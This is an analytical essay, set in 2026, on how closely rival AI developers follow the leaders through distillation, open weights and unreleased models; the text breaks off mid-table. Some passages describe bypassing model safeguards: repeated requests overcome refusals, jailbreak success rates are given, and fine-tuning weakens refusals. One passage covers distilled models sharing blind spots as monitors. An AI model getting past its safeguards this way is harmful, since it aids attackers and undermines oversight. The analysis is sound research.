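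In July, the White House technology official Michael Kratsios made a more specific accusation. He alleged that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 on a large scale for its new model, Kimi K3 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (Stan, 2026) reports that a White House official also accused Moonshot of using banned chips, and that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers pointed to the lack of evidence for distillation and to Kimi K3's own technical innovations. These innovations don't settle the dispute, since a company can invent a better design and still train it on a rival's answers.

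### How much time distillation saves

Nobody has published a good estimate of how long it takes to copy a model by distillation. Anthropic says it takes a fraction of the time needed to develop one independently, but gives no number. It also reports that when it released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A follower can apparently start distilling a new model within a day of its release, but it still has to train, test and release its own.

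R1's distillation into Qwen shows that the effect can be large. But the experiment probably overstates what a rival could gain from Claude or GPT, because Qwen could learn from R1's full reasoning. It also measured final scores rather than how many months a rival would save. Guo and colleagues found distillation economical and effective, but concluded that advancing beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

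The best recent evidence comes from followers that partly lost access. In The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), unnamed sources say that the Chinese company Z.AI missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5. One of them partly blames better safeguards against distillation at OpenAI and Anthropic. Z.AI then hoped to finish by the end of the year, but new chip limits could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) also lists DeepSeek among the companies facing delays.

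A few months' delay at one company is weak evidence, especially since the safeguards caused only part of it. Z.AI also had another way to improve its models. On 23 November it released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and said that a new design let the model match others three or four times as large. It would be an overstatement to attribute all of the followers' progress to distillation, but losing access does seem to delay them somewhat.

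### Limits on copying

To stop followers from copying their models, the leading companies now try to detect suspicious patterns of use, check accounts more strictly and make outputs less useful for training. Anthropic also shares technical warning signs with rival labs.

One company's defences against copying help less if its competitors' models are easier to copy. The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* reports that many Chinese developers switched to Gemini after Anthropic and OpenAI tightened their controls. Gemini scores nearly as well as their models on general tests, so the developers probably lost little by switching. Copying is therefore harder to stop when the leading companies' models are similarly capable, since every one of those companies has to block it.

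Governments can also limit the chips that followers use. American export controls already restricted sales of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in other countries. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security says a new rule should stop this workaround (BIS, 2026).

The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. Data centres that already provide such services have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies.

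"Significant" means a total processing performance above 12 million. This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it handles, and linked data centres count together. An H800 scores roughly 15,800, so about 760 of them would reach the threshold. DeepSeek used 512 for R1's reinforcement learning, which would have been under the threshold. But R1 is almost two years old, and Z.AI designed GLM-5.5 with more than four times as many parameters as R1.

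Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' sources. The longer interval would increase its lag even if each new model came out as close to the frontier as before. Kimi K2.6 was five months behind at release. If later models also start five months behind and arrive every six months, Moonshot's lag will grow from five to eleven months between releases and average eight. If they arrive once a year, it will reach 17 months and average eleven. With less computing power, the models may also start further behind.

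The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes the chip rule and the action against distillation as a combined attack on methods that Chinese developers have long relied on. By early December, the rule was too new for its effect to show in model scores. If the lag grows sharply in 2027, that would suggest followers had stayed close partly because they had access to the leaders' outputs and chips.

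### Can AIs share what they learn?

Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that AIs with different designs would find it hard to share what they had learned. R1 is strong evidence against this for today's models. Training on its 800,000 examples gave much of R1's skill in mathematics to models from two other companies, with different designs and far fewer parameters. The examples contain about 4.3 billion tokens, 0.03% as many as V3-Base was trained on.

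The transfer was incomplete. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 7 points lower than R1 on the AIME and 9 points lower on GPQA Diamond. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, beat GPT-4o in mathematics but did much worse in science. As Yudkowsky expected, each student model had to learn from examples, but this was a fairly small obstacle for models that already read and wrote the same languages.

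His argument could still apply later. Distillation works only if a follower can obtain the leader's outputs, and a company can keep its best model to itself. Future AIs might also do most of their reasoning in a form that other models can't read.

### Parity without independence

A follower that learns from a leader's outputs can reach similar scores without becoming independent of it. Its progress may slow as soon as the leader cuts off access, as Z.AI's progress seems to have done. It may also inherit the leader's mistakes. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning. If Claude gave high grades to some kinds of subtly bad answers, DeepSeek's training would have rewarded them too.

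Shared mistakes would weaken the mutual correction that Goertzel and Pitt hope for among AGIs of similar strength. Suppose each of three AIs has a 10% chance of overlooking a certain kind of misconduct. If their failures are independent, all three will overlook it only 0.1% of the time. If they have the same blind spot because they learned from the same teacher model, all three will overlook it 10% of the time, so the extra two add no protection.

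A follower doesn't necessarily acquire the leader's safeguards either. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 gave unsafe answers 86% of the time to prompts designed to trick models into breaking their rules, compared with 12% for o1. The comparison is somewhat unfair to R1, because o1 probably had outside filters and refused most of the requests. With DeepSeek's filter, R1's rate fell to 4%, but people who download the model don't have to use the filter.

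Followers can also change a model's values on purpose. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude write politically safe replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to avoid such subjects. Distillation could therefore produce models that differ where their developers want them to but share the faults that nobody has noticed, which is nearly the opposite of the community that Goertzel and Pitt hoped for.

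## Open-weight models and how far they trail

An open-weight release gives rivals the complete model, not just the part they could get by distilling a closed one. The gap between the best open and best closed models therefore shows how long a new ability stays with the few companies that had it first.

### The main releases

Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), measured the lag of several well-known open-weight models in days, counting back from the day their weights became public. The scores come from Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, which uses the same scale across years. The table adds ECI scores and other details for some of the models.

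| Weights public | Model | Developer | Position at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Llama 2 | Meta | ECI of 113, when GPT-4 had 126 |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 days behind |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 days behind |
| July 2025 | Qwen3 235B, July version | Alibaba | ECI of 146, when Grok 4 had 147 |
| April 2026 | Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot | ECI of 152, five months behind |
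| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | Probably the best open model at the time |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 95 days behind |
| August 2026 (planned date) | GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | Best open model on Epoch AI's cyber index |
| October 2026 | Mistral Large 4 | Mistral | One trillion parameters, trained in Europe |
| November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 64 days behind |
| December 2026 | Ergo | Amazon | 175 days behind, but the best American open model |

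Meta reached the frontier in 2024 by training with a large amount of computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Llama 3.1 took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. Chinese companies then took the lead among open-weight models with far less computing power. Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored about 20 points higher than Llama 3.1 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) with less than a sixth of the training computation. OpenAI released an open model, gpt-oss-120b, in August 2025, but it scored five points below Alibaba's Qwen3.

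Developers have become more cautious about releasing weights. Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3.1 Pro for 12 days before it put the weights on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports. Mistral planned three weeks of testing with developers, security experts and government authorities before releasing the weights of Large 4. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Mistral also used the time for extra training. Z.ai delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws.

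### Why the estimates differ

Estimates of the lag range from about two to seven months. Besides Epoch AI and Raschka, two government bodies have tested open models: the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | ECI, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 months (90% interval 1.1 to 5.3), often rounded to three |
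| Epoch AI, May 2026 | ECI, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 if near-ties don't count |
| AISI, summer 2026 | GLM-5.2 on short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, summer 2026 | GLM-5.2 on long simulated attacks | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months overall, 4 in cyber |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Understanding photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 on a cyber index | 6 to 7 months |
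| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro on the Progress Index | 64 days at release, 93 on 3 December |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Ergo on the Progress Index | 175 days at release, 177 on 3 December |

Much of the difference between estimates comes from how they treat near-ties. Llama 3.1 scored two ECI points below Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI considered that difference too small to matter, so it treated the gap as closed until OpenAI released its first reasoning models that September. Raschka puts the same model 71 days behind, counting from the release of GPT-4o. Epoch's estimate of the lag rose from three months in October to four in May, but only the October figure includes that summer, and the rise is well within October's margin of error. It is therefore poor evidence that open models are falling further behind.

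The lag also depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 52 days behind when Moonshot began selling access on 23 October and 93 days behind on 3 December, although the model had not changed. Its score gap grew proportionally more. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that it started with 55 points on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that by early December, after new releases from the leaders, it trailed the top closed models by 11 or 12 points.

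Open models trail by more on long tasks than on short ones. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a model four months older, on 70 short tasks such as finding a flaw in a program. AISI also had models attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for 11 steps, then stalled, and on average got only as far as Opus 4.5. AISI gives the network tests less weight because it has few of them, and a stall may reflect poor planning rather than poor hacking.

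AISI found a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so four to seven months is an improvement for open models. But closed models made some of their largest jumps in cyber ability in April 2026, and AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat them. Epoch AI's later estimate for GLM-5.3 is longer, which may partly reflect those jumps, though the two organizations use different tests.

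Epoch AI also estimates that Chinese models, open and closed, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. This gap is easy to confuse with the open-weight lag, but it is longer, partly because the open models of 2023 and 2024 include Meta's, which are American.

### Do public benchmarks overstate open models?

Epoch AI's suspicion that developers tune open models harder to public tests rests on evidence that these models do worse on private ones. Amazon (2026) supplied a good example in its announcement of Ergo. It compared models on public coding and science tests and on tasks from its own businesses that it kept out of Ergo's training. These are percentage scores:

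| Test | Access | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Ergo | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | Public | 77.9 | 74.2 | 71.3 | 71.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Public | 63.3 | 46.2 | 65.2 | 58.3 |
| FrontierSWE v2 | Public | 29.3 | 31.5 | 62.3 | 65.5 |
| Terminal-Bench Science | Public | 35.7 | 21.3 | 61.2 | 67.9 |
| AI SWE | Private | 58.6 | 65.4 | 85.3 | 80.8 |
| Ultra Long Horizon | Private | 13.1 | 20.5 | 60.1 | 44.9 |

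Kimi K3.1 Pro leads Opus 5.5 by almost seven points on DeepSWE but trails it by 27 on AI SWE, which raises the suspicion that some benchmark scores may overstate how well open-weight models compare with the best closed ones. GLM-5.3's results raise the same suspicion. Z.ai reported that the model beat Anthropic's and OpenAI's best on CyberGym, a public test of finding known security flaws, but it is more than half a year behind on Epoch AI's broader cyber index.

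Tuning can't be the whole explanation, though, because both open models are also far behind on FrontierSWE and Terminal-Bench Science, which are public. DeepSWE may just be a poor test for separating strong models, since even Claude Fable 5.2 scores only 75.2% on it. Amazon's private tasks are also an imperfect test, because Ergo trails Kimi K3.1 Pro on most of the public tests but beats it on all the private ones. Moonshot may have tuned its model to public tests, or Amazon may have built Ergo for Amazon's kind of work.

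Other errors make the gap look too large. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated open models because it made no special effort to get their best performance. Epoch AI said in October 2025 that the gap probably looked larger than it was, because the newest open models didn't have enough results to be scored.

A large gap in scores can also correspond to a fairly short lag in time. On AI SWE, Kimi K3.1 Pro beats GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released a little over six months before Moonshot published Kimi's weights. Raschka's estimate of 64 days is therefore probably too short for difficult work, but an estimate of years would be just as wrong. Four to seven months is a better guess.

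### The 2012 case for open development

Goertzel and Pitt preferred open development of AGI, though they called this an intuition and didn't try to prove it. They distrusted self-appointed elites that claim to know what is best for everyone, and they thought an open project could draw on far more people's intelligence. They cited a saying from open-source software, "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", and added that outside theorists can find flaws in a design only if they can see it. They also doubted that secrecy reliably protects a project, because someone might subvert its leaders, an outside power might seize it, or a member might defect.

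They conceded that terrorists or other malevolent people could build something terribly destructive from an open AGI project. They were somewhat reassured that terrorist groups made little use of the dangerous technical knowledge already public, apparently because their members seldom had the engineering skill. They didn't claim to know how far this protection went, and concluded that "neither the open nor closed approach qualifies as a panacea".

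The argument about bugs applies only partly to open weights. Goertzel and Pitt had in mind something like Linux, where anyone can read the code and suggest changes. Moonshot and Amazon train their models privately and then publish the weights, trillions of numbers that nobody can read like a program. Outsiders do learn from the weights, and AISI says some of its safety research requires access to them. But outsiders usually can't see the training data or influence the next model before its release.

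The reassurance about skill now looks the weakest, because a strong model can supply much of the engineering that such groups lacked. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 experiment in which GLM-5.3 built working one-click attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each. It worked from security fixes that were already public but had not yet reached users. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that researchers found open-source AI agents being used in an automated cyberattack on Taiwan's government.

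### Who can run or retrain a trillion-parameter model?

Anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, but few people own a machine that can run it. The model has about three trillion parameters. Compressed to four bits each, they take up

3 × 10¹² × 0.5 bytes = 1.5 terabytes.

A good graphics card for a home computer has 24 or 32 gigabytes of memory, while Nvidia's H200, a data-centre chip, has 141. The parameters alone fill 11 H200s, so an operator would probably use two servers with eight each. Amazon's Ergo, which has 1.1 trillion parameters, fits on one such server. Running it may still take some work because Amazon optimised it for its own chips, according to a TechCrunch passage quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026).

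Renting chips makes this much easier. At an assumed $3 per chip per hour, 16 chips cost $48 an hour, which a small company, a university group or a criminal gang could afford. Most users don't need to rent chips, since they can pay a hosting company per request. AISI estimated that one long attack on its simulated network would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with Claude Opus.

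Retraining takes more hardware. Adjusting all of a model's parameters requires about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, by a common rule of thumb. For Ergo, that is 17.6 terabytes, or the memory of about 125 H200 chips. Training a small add-on while leaving the original parameters alone needs less hardware, and is often enough to change a model's style or weaken its refusals.

Building a comparable model from scratch costs far more than running or modifying one. Mistral trained Large 4 on 4,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips for about two months, according to *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026). That is nearly six million chip-hours, or about $17 million at the same assumed price, excluding salaries and failed experiments. So thousands of organisations could run one of these models and many could modify it, but only a few could have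 made it.

Running a model of a given capability also takes less powerful hardware over time. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a home graphics card matched the best models from a year or less before. If that lag still holds, home computers will be able to run models as capable as today's best by the end of 2027.

### What open weights do to mutual checks

Nobody can switch off everyone's access to an open model. When people run their own copies, the developer can't raise the price, withdraw the model or change it without their knowledge. Mistral uses this to sell to businesses that worry about losing access to closed AI (Nolan, 2026, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*).

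Access to open-weight models can also help one party investigate another. Axios reports that Hugging Face, while looking into a breach that involved OpenAI's models, turned to GLM-5.2 because safeguards on leading American models blocked its requests for help. This is one of the clearer examples of what advocates of many AIs had hoped for. Hugging Face would have found the breach harder to investigate if every capable model had belonged to a company with similar safeguards.

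The same features make correction harder. A company that finds a dangerous fault in a closed model can monitor its use, ban accounts, add a filter or take the model down everywhere at once. AISI points out that a developer permanently loses these options when it releases the weights, because copies keep circulating and running on private machines. The developer can publish a safer version, but users don't have to install it. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Z.ai acknowledged that it wouldn't be able to control how people used or modified the model.

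People with the weights can also often easily reverse the safeguards trained into a model. Sometimes repeating a request is enough to get past them. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's cyber tasks, but complied after the testers asked again a few times. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 would help develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did, although it may resist hijacking and jailbreaks better than other Chinese open models.

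Goertzel and Pitt wanted the other members of a community to correct one that goes wrong. But an open model may have thousands of copies under thousands of owners, and stopping one copy doesn't stop the rest. The lag gives defenders with access to the best closed models time to find and repair weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. AISI puts the lag at four to seven months, which it describes as a short window for this work. A smaller lag would make open models a better counterweight to the leading companies but would also shorten the window.

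Open-weight models are still a weak counterweight on the hardest work. Kimi K3.1 Pro completes 13% of Amazon's longest tasks, compared with 73% for Claude Fable 5.2. Kimi K3.1 Pro could still be useful as a monitor, since checking another system's work is often easier than doing it, but the two are not the "roughly equally powerful" agents that Goertzel and Pitt described.

### Many users, few makers

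The record of open-weight models supports Hanson's expectation that gains would spread. Open developers have repeatedly matched closed models within two to seven months and, as measured by the ECI, have done so since 2024 with modest amounts of computation. So far, this record and the copying of R1 both count against Yudkowsky's view that gains would stay local.

However, few developers can keep up. Only two of the open models in Amazon's comparison, Ergo and Kimi K3.1 Pro, beat GPT-5.5 on AI SWE, more than seven months after GPT-5.5 came out. Mistral Large 4 and GLM-5.3 scored well below it. Open weights have therefore let a great many people use strong AI without giving them a say in what the next model will be. If Moonshot and a few others stopped publishing their weights, people would keep the models they had, but those would fall further behind with every closed release.

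All of these lags start from the day a closed model became public, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

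## Unreleased models in 2026: Claude Mythos and the refuted Exponential Time Hypothesis

A public ranking can show two companies as equal while one of them privately uses a much better model. Outsiders rarely see such models, but they got two partial views in 2026. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and published its test scores, but did not make it generally available. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic each used unreleased models to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a famous conjecture in computer science, and published within about a day of each other.

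Both cases suggest private leads of weeks or a few months between these two companies. They provide almost no evidence about what Google, Meta or the Chinese developers had in private.

### Why Anthropic held Mythos back

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It said it limited access because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in existing software. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic rated it above all but the most skilled human security researchers. An attacker with such a model could do a lot of damage before anyone fixed the flaws, so Anthropic wanted defenders to have it first.

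Anthropic set up a consortium, Project Glasswing, whose members could use the model to search their own software, and committed up to $100 million in usage credits. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) says that companies critical to the internet and maintainers of open-source software got access first. Anthropic later extended the project to about 150 more organisations. It also published a 244-page model card, a technical report on a model's abilities and risks. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic had never before published one for a model it wasn't selling.

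The security argument is credible, but a shortage of computing power may also have influenced Anthropic's decision. The shortage was so severe that spring that Anthropic's services often failed, as Second Thoughts describes, and the company would have struggled to offer a more demanding model to everyone. Whatever its motives, the effect on the race was that Anthropic's engineers could use Mythos for their own research, while outsiders could use it only for cybersecurity.

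Nine weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 to vetted partners and Claude Fable 5 to the public. DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!* describes Fable 5 as a version for general use with unprecedented limits on what users can do. Anthropic has kept this arrangement, apart from an interruption that summer when the US government forced a withdrawal. It also restricted the next version, Mythos 5.1, to a small set of vetted organisations.

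### How long the lead lasted

Mythos Preview was a large improvement on Anthropic's previous best model. DataNorth's *Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview with focus on cybersecurity* reports that it scored 83.1% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, compared with 66.6% for Claude Opus 4.6, then two months old. Both models are Anthropic's, so the comparison doesn't show whether Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI.

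Epoch AI's scores for public models allow a rough estimate of Anthropic's private lead. In the later fit of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Fable 5 scores 162.5. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the best public model was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, which scores 158.6. If Mythos Preview was about as capable as Fable 5, Anthropic was about four points ahead of any public model, equal to a little over three months of average progress. Sixteen days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scores 161.7, less than one point below Fable 5.

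The estimate could be too high or too low. Anthropic had two more months to improve the model before it released Fable 5, so Mythos Preview may have been weaker. But Fable 5 may have lost points because of its restrictions that Mythos Preview would have earned.

The lead probably lasted longer in the areas where Mythos was strongest. In May, Second Thoughts reported a widespread view that GPT-5.5 was only on a par with Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic's best generally available model, and credited Mythos with breaking records in software development. The evidence on cybersecurity is mixed. The UK's AI Security Institute places some of the largest jumps by closed models in April, the month of both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, associates expert cybersecurity ability with a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had not released by mid-May. So OpenAI took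 about two weeks to come close to Mythos in general ability, and perhaps a few months in hacking and programming.

No company can train a leading model from scratch in 16 days, so OpenAI must have had GPT-5.5 almost ready when Anthropic announced Mythos. GPT-5.5 wasn't a reaction to Mythos, and OpenAI already had a private model better than GPT-5.4 Pro. Much of Anthropic's apparent three-month lead therefore came from comparing its private model with OpenAI's public one.

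The same thing happened in November. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about a week after Claude Fable 5.2, and by 26 November the two companies' best public models were tied at about 174 points on the ECI, according to Michael Parekh's *Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (2026). OpenAI can't have closed Fable 5.2's four-month lead with a week of work.

### A look at OpenAI's private models

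In November, Pachocki published a rarer kind of evidence, a chart of how well OpenAI's models predict text, including one model that OpenAI had not released. A model's perplexity is high if it often assigns a low probability to the text that comes next. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, and lower is better.

Parekh read the values off the chart as about 0.91 for GPT-4, 0.87 for GPT-5.3 Codex (February 2026), 0.76 for GPT-6.2 Astra and about 0.73 for the unreleased model. The unreleased model is 0.03 better than Astra, the best OpenAI model that customers can use. That gap is roughly two months of progress at the pace of 2026, but would have taken about three years at the much slower pace of the three years before 2026.

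The estimate of two months is rough, since an error of 0.01 in reading either value would change it by three weeks. Perplexity also leaves out any gain from reasoning before answering, and OpenAI may need months to turn the new model into a product. Each company measures perplexity on its own data, so no one can compare the 0.73 with a figure from Anthropic. The chart therefore gives a fair idea of how far OpenAI's new model is ahead of what its customers can use, but it can't be used to estimate OpenAI's lead over Anthropic.

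### Two refutations in one month

In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about 3-SAT. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether n on-off switches can be set to satisfy a list of rules that each involve three switches. The hypothesis is that every method of solving it needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c greater than zero, so each added switch multiplies this minimum by a constant factor.

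The hypothesis is false. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm. Leaving out less important factors, it is

2^(O(n · log log n / √(log n))).

The fraction log log n / √(log n) shrinks towards zero as n grows, so no fixed c can work. But it shrinks extremely slowly. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the algorithm tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses. The observable universe has about 2^266 atoms. Neither company can use the discovery to solve practical problems faster, so it matters here as evidence about the models that made it.

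Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal research version of Claude found the core algorithm on 16 October, with no human input and 14 million tokens of output. That is about as much text as a hundred long books, though very little for a company that serves millions of users. Researchers then worked with Claude to make the result easier to read.

OpenAI announced its refutation on 26 October. Its model had found the proof earlier, and OpenAI gave it to outside experts before the announcement. *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026) reports that Ryan Williams of MIT led the effort and recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi themselves. Impagliazzo described the first version as completely unreadable, and the team prepared a clearer one before the release. Anthropic posted its paper the same night, California time. Both companies checked their results with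 Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

### What the coincidence shows about hidden parity

For ten days Anthropic had an undisclosed result that would have changed outsiders' view of the race. On 21 October, midway through this period, Fortnow wrote in *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026) that Claude was perhaps not as good at proving theorems as OpenAI's unreleased model. This was a reasonable reading of the public evidence, since OpenAI had just released hundreds of mathematical papers and Fortnow could not have known what Anthropic's research model had done five days earlier.

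The refutations rule out one kind of hidden lead, in which only one company could do mathematics at this level. The other could not then have solved a problem that had resisted experts for 27 years, at least without a large hint. Both companies had therefore passed a very high threshold by late October, but one could still have been much more capable than the other.

The number of problems that the companies tried makes a coincidence less surprising. In *Open No More* (2026), Fortnow reports that OpenAI's release of 6 October contained solutions to 372 major open problems, and that the model had solved fewer than 10% of the problems it received. OpenAI must therefore have tried more than 3,700. Suppose Anthropic's model tried the same 3,700 but could solve only 37 of them, a tenth as many. If the two models' successes were unrelated, they would still be expected to share

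3,700 × (372 / 3,700) × (37 / 3,700) ≈ 3.7 solutions.

In practice they would probably share more, because some problems are easier for any model. So the models could share one success even if one can solve ten times as many problems as the other. A much more informative test would give both models the same long list of unsolved problems and the same computing budget, then compare all the results.

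The companies also choose similar targets, since a solution to a famous problem is easy to advertise. Anthropic describes how Jarred Sumner, an employee who isn't a mathematician, asked an unreleased Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. The model's first 650 ideas failed. On a second attempt, it coordinated about 60 copies of itself for a day and a half and found a new lower bound, but didn't prove the hypothesis. If both companies regularly give their models the best-known problems, they will sometimes solve the same one in the same month.

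Shared methods could have brought the dates of the two refutations closer together. Both models learned from much the same mathematical literature, and both of their algorithms count the solutions to a formula instead of only checking whether one exists. Anthropic's paper cites a lot of work on tensors, the arrays of numbers that underlie fast matrix multiplication. OpenAI had published a major advance in matrix multiplication on 6 October, ten days before Claude's discovery. Anthropic calls the two refutations independent, and there is no sign that either company saw the other's proof. But Claude may have learned from OpenAI's earlier release, in which case Anthropic's speed would be partly another example of one company's gains spreading to another.

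The publication dates are the weakest evidence of all. Anthropic would have lost much of the credit by waiting once OpenAI had announced its result, so it may have rushed out a paper that it would otherwise have polished for weeks. The interval that matters is between the discoveries, and Anthropic's date of 16 October establishes only one end of it.

The refutations are therefore good evidence that neither company was years ahead in mathematics, but weak evidence that they were level. The quick replies to Mythos Preview and Fable 5.2 are stronger evidence of hidden parity, because they involve many tests rather than one problem.

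### How much AI speeds up AI research

Hidden parity matters most if AI can speed up its own development, because a company could then use a private model to build the next one sooner. Second Thoughts argues that AI began to speed up its own development only in 2026. In a joint statement printed by Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, signatories including the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence wrote that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. They added that nobody can easily predict how much this would accelerate progress.

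Speeding up one task speeds up the whole project by much less. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* reports that models now complete software tasks that take a professional a full day. Suppose that writing code takes up 40% of a research project and AI makes it five times faster. The project then takes 60% + 8% = 68% of the original time, so it runs less than 1.5 times as fast. Even if coding took no time at all, the project would run only 1.67 times as fast. Researchers still have to wait for chips to run their experiments, and they have to choose the experiments and interpret the results themselves until AI can do that too.

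How fast the models are improving depends greatly on the measure used. By Parekh's reading of OpenAI's chart, log-perplexity fell about five times as much in 2026 as in the previous three years together, or 15 times as fast. The top score on the ECI rose from 158.6 on 5 March to 174 on 9 November, or about 23 points a year, which is only one and a half times the average pace since 2024.

The perplexity figure almost certainly exaggerates the effect of AI on research. OpenAI's models improved greatly in 2024 and 2025 by learning to reason, which perplexity doesn't capture, so it understates progress in those years. The world's AI computing capacity also doubles about every seven months, according to Second Thoughts, and would have more than tripled in a year without any help from AIs doing research.

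The ECI figure is also fragile, because it compares scores that Epoch AI published at different times and depends heavily on one release. On 23 October the top score was 169, a pace of only 16 points a year since March, close to the old trend. November's jump may be the start of an acceleration, but not a local one, since OpenAI and Anthropic both reached 174 within weeks.

These numbers measure the total speed of progress, not the part that AI causes. To isolate that part, a company would have to give some research teams the best models and others only older ones, keep staff and chips equal, and compare the results. A speed-up of up to about 1.5 times would fit the ECI record, but a tenfold speed-up of all AI research would be very hard to reconcile with it, unless the companies were keeping most of the gains private or new ideas had become much harder to find.

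### Feedback in a software-driven takeoff

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), written for the research group Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson gave numerical estimates for a version of Yudkowsky's question about the returns on self-improvement. They considered a stage at which AI does all the research on AI software while the number of chips stays fixed. Better software would then let each chip do more research, which would further improve the software.

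The key parameter, r, is the number of times software doubles in efficiency when the total research done so far doubles. If r is 2, doubling the total research makes software four times as efficient. If r is 0.5, it makes software only about 1.4 times as efficient, because the remaining ideas are harder to find.

In the simplest version, let R be the total research so far and S the efficiency of the software. Then

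S = R^r, and dR/dt is proportional to S.

Each doubling of S therefore takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. With r = 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, so progress slows even though AI does all the work. With r = 1, every doubling takes the same time. With r = 2, each doubling takes only 71% as long as the last, and progress accelerates until it meets a limit the model leaves out, such as the time experiments take.

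Now suppose that a company enters this stage three months ahead of its rival. Both have the same number of chips, and both need six months for their first doubling. The rival follows exactly the same path three months later and learns nothing from the leader. This is how many times more efficient the leader's software is than the follower's:

| Months since the leader began | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
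|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
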